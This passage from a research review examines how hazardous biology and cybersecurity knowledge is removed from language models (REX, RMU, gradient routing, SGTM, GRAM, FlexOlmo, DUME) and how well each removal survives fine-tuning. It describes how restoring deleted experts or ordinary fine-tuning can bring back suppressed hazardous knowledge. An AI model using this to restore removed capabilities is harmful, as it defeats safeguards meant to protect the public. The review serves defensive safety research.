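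In that case, the removable experts could raise the score without supplying most of the knowledge. The cleanup trains the experts in layers 7 to 9 to distort the hidden states of hazardous text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 research note on a dense model, attributes much of RMU's effect to this kind of noise. Part of the effect seems to go deeper, since the model still lacked some answers without the noise. The cleanup never changed the removable experts, and when they return, they take most of the router's weight on hazardous biology text, including in layers 7 to 9. If they take 70%, the distorting experts keep only 30%, and later layers receive something closer to a normal hidden state, though the shared expert's distortion would remain. The original experts in those later layers could then use their stored knowledge again.

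The other experiments fit this explanation. In three of the six, restoring the removable experts brought the score to about the level that the remaining weights had reached alone before the cleanup, or lower. On Gemma 4, for example, the restored biology score was 71.0%, compared with 70.2% for the remaining weights alone before the cleanup. In principle, the whole recovery in these cases could come from bypassing the cleanup. On Qwen3.5, the restored biology score was 18 points higher than the remaining weights had scored alone, so the removable experts there seem to do more than bypass the cleanup.

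An explanation more favourable to REX is that the knowledge was in both places. Qwen3.5's removable experts are copies of experts that stay in the model at half strength. The cleanup may have erased one copy, and restoring the removable experts brought back the other. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, warn of a similar ambiguity in dense models. If an unlearned model recovers its answers when some of its original parts are restored, those parts may have supplied the knowledge, so the recovery doesn't show that the model had kept it. With REX, the risk is the opposite mistake of crediting the restored experts with knowledge that the rest of the model had all along.

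Restoring the removable experts in only some layers would help show whether the recovery comes from knowledge they hold or from bypassing the cleanup. On Qwen3.5, the informative test is to restore them only in layers 7 to 9, where they would weaken the distortion but could supply only the knowledge held in those three layers' experts. If the biology score rose from 32.4% to near 63%, most of the recovery would come from bypassing the cleanup.

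Those few experts may also hold some biology knowledge, so the test needs a control. Feng and colleagues argue that a test of unlearning should add as little information to the model as possible, and a control can at least measure how much the experts add. A researcher would put the same experts into the same three layers of the pre-cleanup model, which has no distortion to get around. If they raise the score by 2 points there and by 30 points after the cleanup, about 28 of the 30 points don't reflect knowledge that only those experts can supply. The cleanup could still have erased a duplicate of their knowledge from those three layers, but that leaves far fewer places where it could have been.

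The reverse test, with removable experts everywhere except layers 7 to 9, is harder to interpret. A large recovery would be good evidence that those experts store the knowledge, because the distortion would still be there. A small recovery would prove little, since even an expert that holds the answer may fail on a distorted input. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) dealt with a related problem in dense models, where restoring one component could help others recover in later layers. The researchers therefore repeated their experiments with the other components held fixed. For REX, this would mean recording the hidden states after layer 9 with and without the removable experts, then running the later layers on each version, both with and without their own removable experts.

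## Can knowledge be confined to removable modules from the start of training?

SEUF, GRIP and REX all start from a trained model, so even REX, by Jin and colleagues, has to move hazardous knowledge before deleting it. A developer who plans for removal before training can instead decide which parameters each text can change. If only one module is trained on virology papers, deleting that module should leave a model that never learned virology.

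The simplest prevention is data filtering, or leaving hazardous texts out of the training data. Researchers treat a filtered model as the standard that other methods should match. But filtering requires reliable labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but 56% of what it removes is harmless. A developer who also wants a version that retains the hazardous knowledge, for virologists, has to train a second model. With removable modules, one training run could produce both versions.

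### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic technique. The whole network makes each prediction as usual, but a mask determines which parts learn from it. For an activation a and a mask value m, the network uses

$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$$

where sg(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The value of a′ is always a, so the prediction doesn't change, but the gradient that flows back through it is multiplied by m. If m is 0 for ordinary neurons and 1 for a reserved group whenever the text is about virology, the error signal reaches the layer's input weights only through the reserved group.

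To use this for unlearning, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, route the target text to them during training, delete them afterwards, and briefly train the model on ordinary text to repair the damage. They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target was any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They hid the labels of some of these stories, so that every method treated those stories as ordinary text. When any labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the target knowledge than filtering did.

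Cloud and colleagues explain this by an effect they call absorption. The labelled stories first create features for forests in the reserved neurons. These neurons stay active on unlabelled stories and help to predict them, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the hidden state. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

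Absorption requires the reserved part to be active on unlabelled text, and in a mixture-of-experts model it may not be. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that processes each text with only one expert per layer, chosen by the text's label. Unlabelled forest stories went to the expert for ordinary text, which learned about forests from them, so the forest expert could not absorb anything from those stories. Deleting the forest expert was useless unless every story had a label. A removable expert behind a learned router could have the same weakness, since it can absorb only from the tokens that the router sends to it.

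The method's main drawback is the harm it does to general ability. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows the prediction error before and after they deleted those neurons. The last column follows a short repair on web text and retraining on two virology documents:

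| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology papers | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Educational web pages | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion alone hurt ordinary text slightly more than virology. The removal looks selective only in the last column, where error is still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web pages. Excluding the routed words still leaves a virology gap of 0.17, so the effect isn't limited to those words.

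### What SGTM changed

Shilov and colleagues traced part of the problem to where the mask acts. A feed-forward network computes h = σ(Ux) and then y = Vh, where σ is a simple nonlinear function. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, the gradient for the second matrix is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V} = \delta\,h^{\top}$$

Masking the gradient at h stops U from learning, but V's gradient depends only on δ and h, so V still learns from the target text. The mask also blocks the error signal that should pass through h to earlier layers, which distorts their training.

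Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero just before the update. It reserves some attention heads as well as neurons, in every layer, and treats text in three ways:

| Text | Parameters used to predict | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as ordinary | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |
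| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row trains the model to work without its reserved parameters, so deleting them should do less harm.

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. They measured how much Spanish the other parameters learned by the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to see to predict Spanish equally well. When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, this number was 965,000. The ratio of the second number to the first, which they call leakage, is 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from any text the filter misses.

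Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but the leakage figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even if some knowledge of Spanish remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments but not in the leakage measurements.

A more realistic test trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the target. It compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, SGTM left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. On the related subjects, its final performance was between that of the two filtered models. Absorption predicts this pattern, because medical articles contain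 biology that a weak filter misses but SGTM can still direct to the reserved parameters.

An ordinary model needs 5% to 6% less computation than an SGTM model to reach the same general performance. The gap was larger in the bilingual experiment, where SGTM's final performance on English was about what a filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

### GRAM

SGTM reserves parameters for one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects, so that a developer can remove any combination of them. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has a large core feed-forward network that is always active and a small auxiliary network for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the active ones:

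$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_1 = 1$$

$E_1$ is the core network, and each of the other $m_i$ is 1 if that subject's module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the text's label determines these values. After training, the developer sets them according to who is using the model.

Virology text always updates the virology module. It also updates the core, including the attention layers, with a probability that Roland and colleagues set to 0.5 in their main experiment. Ordinary text always updates the core and, with a probability of 0.2, also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module. This trains the core to work with or without modules.

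GRAM therefore doesn't fully isolate the restricted subjects. In the main experiment, training used each virology text about three times and updated the core on roughly half of those passes, so the core learned from a typical text once or twice. The virology module was always active during these updates and could handle part of the prediction. The design doesn't guarantee that deleting a module removes its subject, so that claim depends on measurements.

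Roland and colleagues also tested a small model trained on children's stories without this compromise. When restricted text never updated the core, the model performed worse on ordinary text and on the restricted topics it was meant to keep. Letting restricted text always update the core improved performance on both, but the model also kept much more of the knowledge it was meant to lose.

#### The compute ratio

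They report results as a compute ratio, which converts a model's prediction error into training time. Let $L_i(s)$ be the error of an ordinary baseline model on subject i after s training steps. For a model M with error $\ell(M, i)$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}(M,i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M,i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{baseline}},i)\big)}$$

Suppose the baseline's error on virology is 2.8 at step 4,000 and 2.5 when training ends at step 10,000. A model with an error of 2.8 has a compute ratio of 0.4, because the baseline reached that error after 40% of its training steps. The target is a ratio of at least 1 on subjects to keep. On removed subjects, a filtered model's ratio is a better reference than zero, because ordinary text also teaches a model something about how virology papers are written.

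The story experiment shows how high that floor can be. The restricted material was four of 48 story topics, including alien encounters:

| Method | Ordinary topics | Restricted topics kept | Restricted topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering, five separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt, an ordinary unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
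| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM is within about 0.02 of filtering in every column. DEMix fails because it has no shared core, so each expert has to learn English from its own small share of the stories.

#### Hazardous subjects and larger models

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. The training data had about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of ordinary text. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core network. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the ordinary text so that knowledge of how papers are formatted would not count towards the modules' results.

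GRAM again gave results close to those of data filtering on ordinary text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed, with a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. But so did a simpler method, which trains one model on filtered data and then adds a small LoRA adapter for each subject. If the labels are perfect, the core model in this method is never trained on the restricted text, which is a stronger guarantee than GRAM's.

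Switching on all four modules left GRAM's performance on virology unchanged, whereas switching on all four adapters made the adapter model worse in every subject. A single GRAM model can thus serve all 16 combinations of the four subjects. GRAM also did better when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. They treated unlabelled text as ordinary for filtering and the adapters, but in GRAM they passed it through every module and let it update them all. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. On ordinary text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

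The labels in this test were missing at random, so the results probably overstate how well GRAM would work with labels from a real classifier. Classifiers tend to miss texts that differ from the ones they catch, and a module may be worse at absorbing the knowledge in those texts.

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As filtered models grew, they fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but stayed close to it elsewhere, and GRAM followed the same pattern. This is probably because small models mostly learn general language, which ordinary text also provides, while large ones learn more subject-specific knowledge. The evidence is weakest for the two largest sizes, which had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also did suspiciously well on virology,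 which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

These results all measure prediction error. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for the WMDP benchmark to be meaningful, and Roland and colleagues don't report whether their models could answer hazardous questions. Both groups do find that their models relearn a removed subject about as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

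SGTM and GRAM also use dense models with reserved or added modules, and neither has a learned router. Their results are evidence that removable modules can work, but they provide little evidence about the experts in a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, where no label controls what an expert learns.

### Designs with real experts

Cloud and colleagues combined gradient routing with experts and a learned gate, though only in a toy problem. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two kinds of goal, one wanted and one unwanted, and had one expert for each. When the researchers could see which goal the agent had reached, they updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to favour it. After training, the expert for the wanted goal steered the agent fairly well on its own, even if they had seen the outcome in just 1% of attempts. The gate blended two experts, which is much easier than choosing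 8 of 128.

According to *EMO*, restricting an ordinary mixture-of-experts language model to the experts for one domain severely reduces its performance. Several groups have therefore changed how they create the experts.

#### Monet: very many narrow experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, try to make experts so narrow that each handles a single concept. Each layer has 262,144 of them. Storing that many separately would take far too much memory, so in one version of the design each expert combines one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves:

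$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Training needs no subject labels. To remove a domain, a researcher finds the experts the model uses for it and switches them off. Park and colleagues report that this doesn't degrade general performance. The design itself lowers test scores only slightly: the better version, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.0% for a dense model of similar size.

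But switching off an expert in Monet doesn't delete its weights. Each of its halves, $U_i$ and $V_j$, also belongs to 511 other experts. Unless a researcher removes every expert that shares a half, that half stays in the file, and anyone with the weights can switch the expert back on.

Even experts this narrow can mix subjects. One expert, which Park and colleagues label "chemical compounds", activates on the formulas for sulphur dioxide and hypochlorous acid, but also on the "F" in "Formula F2", the name of a product recipe.

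#### FlexOlmo: one expert per data owner

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each owner starts from the same public model and builds a small mixture with two experts per layer. One is a frozen copy of the public feed-forward network, and the owner trains only the other expert and its row in the router. Because every new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public one, the new experts work together reasonably well when Shi and colleagues combine them and stack their router rows into one matrix.

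When a data owner withdraws, they remove their expert and its router row from the model. This removal is exact because no other expert or attention layer was trained on that owner's data. An optional final step makes it slightly less exact, because it tunes the whole router on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private ones.

The separation lowers performance less than one might expect. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 on a range of tests. An ordinary mixture trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much. The full model, with eight experts, averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

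Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert. The model got worse at writing news, and other tasks barely changed. But this was an easy case, because the full model scored only slightly higher on news writing than the public model (80.7 against 76.0). Removing the mathematics expert would be a harder test of whether other tasks get worse, since the full model scores 48.5 on mathematics and the public model 8.2.

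FlexOlmo's guarantee covers a dataset, not a subject. If the public data or another owner's data also contain virology, that knowledge stays in the model after the virology expert is removed.

#### DUME: exact subtraction

Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, build a mixture from dense models that developers have already fine-tuned on different domains. Their method, DUME, turns the feed-forward networks into experts and averages everything else, including attention. It then calculates the router instead of training it. If $X_d$ contains the hidden states of sample texts from domain d, and $Y_d$ marks which expert they belong to, the router's weights, before a final rescaling, are

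$$W = \Big(\sum_d X_d^{\top}X_d + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_d X_d^{\top}Y_d$$

Each domain adds its own term to both sums, so removing a domain means subtracting its terms and recalculating W. Subtraction also removes a model from the averaged parameters. If three models have values of 2, 4 and 9 for some parameter, the average is 5, and removing the third gives (3 × 5 − 9)/2 = 3, the average of the other two.

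Fanì and Ersoy describe this as perfect unlearning, but the result is not always exact. DUME recorded the hidden states in $X_d$ using attention layers averaged across all the original models, including the removed one. For an exact result, a developer has to record the hidden states again with attention layers averaged across only the remaining models, unless the original models differ only in their feed-forward networks.

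Fanì and Ersoy removed experts one at a time in two orders, and the merged model's performance moved toward that of the last expert left. In these runs they kept the original average of the attention layers, so traces of the deleted models remained.

A model can also keep most of its knowledge of a subject after the expert for that subject is removed exactly. Fanì and Ersoy fine-tuned copies of the same billion-parameter base model on mathematics, biology, law and dialogue. They scored each copy on how well it predicted text in every domain, setting the score of each domain's specialist to 100. On legal text, the other three copies scored 32 to 42, so removing the legal expert can remove much of the model's ability to predict such text. On biology text, the other three scored 86 to 91. The base model had evidently already learned most of what was needed to predict biology text, and removing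 an expert does not remove knowledge held in the base model.

#### Clustered gradient routing

*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) avoids subject labels. An algorithm groups the training texts by meaning, and a small router determines which block of parameters learns most from each group. The router directs only gradients, and every prediction still uses the whole model, so a developer can't simply delete a block and instead applies an existing unlearning method to the one that holds the unwanted text. On MUSE and on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, this did less damage to the rest of the model than earlier unlearning methods, with similar forgetting and privacy risk. The approach makes the model easier to repair, but what remains in the block depends on the unlearning method.

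### How the designs compare

| Design | Labels needed for training | Text with a missing or wrong label | Cost in general ability | Compared with a model never trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Some texts, or a few words | Partly absorbed | High; grows with the amount of routed text | Better than imperfect filtering, worse than perfect filtering |
| SGTM | Some texts of each kind | Leakage of 0.5–2% in a small model | 5–6% more computation on Wikipedia | Similar to filtering, judged by prediction error |
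| GRAM | Subject of most texts | Much of it absorbed, with half the labels missing | Small | Similar to filtering, judged by prediction error |
| Monet | None | Doesn't arise in training | About one point on standard tests | Unknown; weights remain |
| FlexOlmo | Owner of each dataset | Stays in whichever expert learned it | Small, at equal computation | Identical for the dataset, apart from router tuning |
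| DUME | Domain of each model and a few sample texts | Stays in whichever expert learned it | Small | Identical for the fine-tuning data if the developer recalculates everything |
| Clustered gradient routing | None | Doesn't arise in training | Less than with ordinary unlearning | Depends on the unlearning method |

The designs with the strongest removal guarantees depend most on correctly sorted training data. Because no other part of the model learns from a module's dataset, FlexOlmo and DUME can remove that dataset's influence exactly, but they cannot isolate virology mislabelled as general web text. SGTM and GRAM can isolate some of this mislabelled material because their modules train alongside the rest of the model, but this joint training can also let some of the knowledge leak into the rest of the model.

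For hazardous knowledge in a model trained on much of the web, mislabelled text seems the bigger danger, which favours SGTM and GRAM. A developer of a mixture-of-experts model could keep a removable module active for every token during training, like a shared expert, so that it could absorb unlabelled text whichever experts the router chose. None of these groups has tried this in a large model with a learned router.

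## Do expert-based methods resist relearning better than dense-model methods?

Most people who fine-tune a published model (train it further on new data) have harmless aims, such as building a better assistant for their customers. But even harmless training can bring back hazardous knowledge if unlearning has only suppressed it.

Whether experts help depends on how a method uses them. Methods that build in modules during pretraining resist relearning about as well as filtering the training data does, although the evidence comes from dense models. REX steers hazardous text to copied experts and then deletes them. It resists relearning better than the dense-model methods that Jin and colleagues tested, but loses much of this advantage when the user, rather than the developer, does the fine-tuning. For methods that change existing experts, such as SEUF, the only evidence is indirect and isn't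 encouraging.

### Relearning in dense models

Doshi and Stickland found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) that ordinary fine-tuning restores knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove, even when the new data are unrelated to the subject. This is strong evidence that unlearning suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. Questions about cooking can't teach a model virology, so any virology it regains after training on them must still have been in its weights.

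Fine-tuning on the removed subject is harder to interpret, because the model may learn the answers from the new text. Researchers can control for this by giving the same training to a model that never saw the subject. If the unlearned model learns faster, some knowledge of the subject probably remained in its weights.

Models trained on filtered data withstand fine-tuning attacks better than unlearned models do, according to *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien and colleagues, which Shilov and colleagues cite. But an attacker can still teach a filtered model the missing knowledge from scratch. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partly if the attacker has much more data or computation than their tests allowed.

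Some newer methods for dense models are designed to survive further training. TAR (2025) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to teach the model to resist them. ILU (2025) adds a term to the loss that should keep the unlearning stable under later fine-tuning. Another method from 2025 uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Jin and colleagues object that all of these leave the knowledge in the model. That may be right, but they didn't include any of the three in their comparison, so REX is still untested against the dense-model methods most likely to match it.

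### REX after ordinary fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of instruction data (requests paired with suitable answers), leaving out the life-science parts of the collection. They trained every model on the same data in the same order for about 500 steps, allowing all parameters to change. For REX, they put the removable experts back, fine-tuned the complete model, and deleted the experts again.

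The table shows WMDP scores before and after fine-tuning, in per cent. The REX scores are for the model without its removable experts.

| | Original model | RMU | REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 → 84.0 | 44.1 → 78.3 | 32.4 → 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 → 84.5 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.6 → 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 → 78.8 | 29.2 → 60.8 | 33.6 → 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 → 55.3 | 27.5 → 40.6 | 28.2 → 27.3 |
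| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9 → 59.1 | 35.7 → 51.2 | 26.3 → 29.8 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8 → 51.1 | 26.8 → 35.7 | 29.4 → 34.0 |

The original models' scores barely changed, so the data evidently taught them little about either subject. The 34 points that Qwen3.5 regained in biology after RMU must therefore have come mostly from knowledge RMU left in the weights.

After fine-tuning, REX had the lowest hazardous score of the usable methods in all six experiments. It scored 20 to 33 points below the next best method in biology, but only 1.5 to 13 points below in cybersecurity. A low score before fine-tuning did not guarantee a low score afterward. Gradient difference lowered Gemma 4's biology score to 28.6%, further than REX did, but fine-tuning raised it back to 77.4%.

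REX's lead came with a loss of general ability that fine-tuning only partly reversed. On Qwen3.5, MMLU after the biology run was 78.7% with REX and 82.0% with RMU.

Jin and colleagues also calculate how much of the original removal is still there after fine-tuning. If W is the WMDP score, then

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{before}}}$$

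where "before" and "after" refer to the unlearned model before and after fine-tuning. REX had lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by 50.8 points, and 40.4 of them remained, so it kept 80%. RMU kept 4.9 of 39.1 points, or 13%. The formula needs no correction for guessing, because the correction would divide both differences by the same number.

A method that removes little knowledge can still keep a high share of its removal after fine-tuning. NPO lowered Qwen3.5's biology score only to 76.4%, and the score was 76.0% after fine-tuning, so it kept all of a very small removal. On Gemma 4, the NPO variant SimNPO kept 82% of its removal, almost the same as REX's 83%, but its final score was 66.9%, compared with 41.3% for REX. The claim that REX is the only method to preserve its removal is therefore fair only among methods that removed a lot.

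NPO's small reduction may also be partly general damage. It lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by five points, and fine-tuning restored only one of them.

### When the user does the fine-tuning

The figure of 42.8% for Qwen3.5 depends on fine-tuning the model with its removable experts attached. Only the developer can do that, because the published model doesn't include them. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models after deletion and cleanup, without putting the experts back. This is much closer to what a user would do, and the scores rose considerably more:

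| | WMDP score, REX fine-tuned after deletion | Share kept, REX fine-tuned before deletion | Share kept, REX fine-tuned after deletion | Share kept, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 63.0 | 80% | 40% | 13% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 64.6 | 53% | 35% | 3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 55.7 | 83% | 51% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 35.9 | 103% | 74% | 56% |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 35.9 | 89% | 71% | 33% |
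| Gemma 4, cyber | 35.7 | 79% | 71% | 63% |

Fine-tuning raised the share of hazardous biology questions that Qwen3.5 could answer, after correcting for guessing, from 10% to about half. The researchers had removed the life sciences from the fine-tuning data, so a user could restore this much of the model's knowledge without trying to.

REX still had an advantage. In biology, it scored 5 to 13 points lower than the best other method after the same fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, it led by 4 to 5 points on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 but had no lead on Gemma 4, where PDU ended at 35.5%.

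A closer comparison is the original model after cleanup alone, since it received the same short RMU run that REX uses. After fine-tuning, the models that also went through relocation and deletion scored about 16 points lower in biology and 2 to 9 points lower in cybersecurity. Relocation and deletion therefore seem to have a lasting effect of their own, at least over 250 million tokens.

The user's case differs slightly from both of these experiments. A developer who follows the whole procedure fine-tunes the complete model, deletes the experts and publishes the result, and users then fine-tune it again. Jin and colleagues don't report this second round of fine-tuning. They also don't report fine-tuning on hazardous text after removal, which a deliberate attacker would try.

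### Why the attached experts help

Jin and colleagues attribute REX's durability to the router, which sends text related to the hazardous subject to the removable experts during the developer's fine-tuning. What the model learns from that text is therefore stored mainly in those experts and is lost when they are removed.

The way a layer combines its experts supports part of this. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the parameters $\theta_i$ of expert i is

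$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} = g_i\,J_i^{\top}\delta$$

where $g_i$ is the expert's router weight and $J_i$ describes how its output depends on its parameters. Suppose the removable experts take 70% of the router's weight on a token. The other selected experts then share the remaining 30%. Without the removable experts, the others share 100%, so for the same δ the push to change them is more than three times as strong.

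But this doesn't show what the rest of the model would have learned from the updates. The fine-tuning data contained little or no life science, so no part of the model could have learned much new hazardous biology from it. Most of the rise from 32.4% to 63.0% must come from regaining access to knowledge that deletion and cleanup had left in the model.

The attached experts may therefore help mainly by keeping fine-tuning from undoing the cleanup. If some ordinary text triggers the distortion that the cleanup created for hazardous text, the model predicts that ordinary text badly, and fine-tuning corrects the experts responsible. With the removable experts attached, the distorting experts have less influence on such text, so fine-tuning corrects them less. The distortion then remains after the developer deletes the removable experts, which keeps the score low.

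Two of the biology results fit this explanation well. After deletion alone, Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% and Intern-S2 scored 64.3%. After deletion, cleanup and fine-tuning, they scored 63.0% and 64.6%, as if fine-tuning had only cancelled the cleanup. Gemma 4, however, reached only 55.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 70.2% after deletion alone. In cybersecurity, all three models also stayed 7 to 12 points below their scores after deletion alone, so part of the cleanup's effect survived fine-tuning.

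The complete models also give mixed support to Jin and colleagues' account. If the removable experts had absorbed most of the recovery, the developer's fine-tuning should have widened the gap between the complete model and the public version, which lacks those experts. In biology, the gap narrowed on all three models. Fine-tuning raised Intern-S2's score by 17 points with the removable experts attached and by 25 points without them, while the gap fell from 48 to 39 points on Qwen3.5 and from 37 to 35 on Gemma 4. In cybersecurity, the gap grew by five points on Qwen3.5 and by two on Gemma 4. This comparison is imperfect because the complete models were often close to their original scores already and had little left to regain.

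Both explanations predict a low score for the public model at release, but they differ on how long the score will stay low. If distortion from the cleanup keeps it low, a user's own fine-tuning could remove that distortion, and the 42.8% would then apply only to the model as published.

The developer's fine-tuning also restored some ordinary biology knowledge. REX had lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU's biology and health subjects from 86.9% to 66.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 72.8%. The three models regained 30% to 42% of their losses in these subjects and 17% to 47% of their losses on the hazardous questions. This suggests that REX had suppressed some of the harmless knowledge rather than erasing it, and that fine-tuning restores some hazardous knowledge too.

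### Methods that change existing experts

Zhuang and colleagues tested whether knowledge removed with SEUF could be recovered, and Zhu and colleagues did the same for GRIP. Neither group changed the model's weights in these tests, though an attacker who has the weights could. Xie and colleagues report no recovery test for TRACE.

The best available evidence comes from a control in the REX experiments. When Jin and colleagues applied the cleanup to original models, they changed only experts in three layers (plus, on Gemma 4 in biology, the dense network that runs beside them) and left the routers and attention layers frozen. This is a form of expert-level unlearning, although it doesn't select experts by their use. The separately tuned RMU changed all the parameters in three layers. After the same fine-tuning, the two compare as follows:

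| | Experts only, WMDP score | Experts only, share kept | All parameters in three layers, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 41.6 → 78.8 | 11% | 13% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 33.3 → 81.0 | 5% | 3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 48.5 → 71.5 | 24% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 31.8 → 43.5 | 55% | 56% |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 30.9 → 44.7 | 51% | 33% |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 30.9 → 37.6 | 66% | 63% |

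Confining RMU to experts made no consistent difference to how well the unlearning resisted relearning. In biology, fine-tuning reversed at least three quarters of RMU's effect on every model. The two versions of RMU used somewhat different settings, so small differences in the table mean little.

SEUF could be even easier to reverse, because it changes only one expert and its router. Fine-tuning could repair that expert or lower its router score until another expert takes its place. TRACE changes more experts but still leaves most of them unchanged. GRIP can change all the active experts, so fine-tuning may have more to undo. But if GRIP also works largely by disturbing hidden states, a small repair might be enough to reverse it.

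Restricting unlearning to a few experts protects general ability because most of the network doesn't change. For the same reason, it may leave most of the hazardous knowledge in place, so later training would only have to reverse a small change to recover it. Selecting the right experts would avoid this problem only if those experts held most of the knowledge, which the evidence on localisation makes unlikely.

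### Modules built in during pretraining

Shilov and colleagues tested how well SGTM, which trains reserved parameters on the target subject and then deletes them, resists relearning. They fine-tuned all the parameters of 254-million-parameter models on half biology and half other Wikipedia text, and counted the steps each model needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model trained on all of Wikipedia. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology.

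| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The biology articles in the training data contain about 137 million tokens. An attacker needed about two thirds of that much text to restore biology knowledge after SGTM, but only a tenth after RMU. For SGTM and the filtered models, restoring the knowledge is close to teaching the subject from scratch.

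A model can also relearn slowly because it is generally worse, and SGTM predicted general text slightly less well than the filtered models. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models from earlier in training, when they were slightly worse than SGTM on general text. SGTM then needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the model trained without biology articles, and it stayed ahead of the more strictly filtered model only for about the first 100 steps. SGTM's error on biology also fell faster at first than the error of the model trained without biology articles, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial. Overall, SGTM is roughly as durable as ordinary filtering, and most of the removal seems to be deep.

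Shilov and colleagues report the fine-tuning test only for a strict version of SGTM, which would be of little use to a developer who also wants a model for virologists. Even with its reserved parameters in place, this version predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. A looser version reduced this compute penalty to 30%, but it also kept more biology after deletion, with a penalty of 88% compared with 99% for the strict version.

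Roland and colleagues used much less text to test GRAM, which gives each restricted subject its own small module in every layer. They fine-tuned their main models, which have 800 million parameters, on 512 passages from each removed subject. These passages contained about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the training text on that subject. They made up to 200 passes over the passages and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as data filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training.

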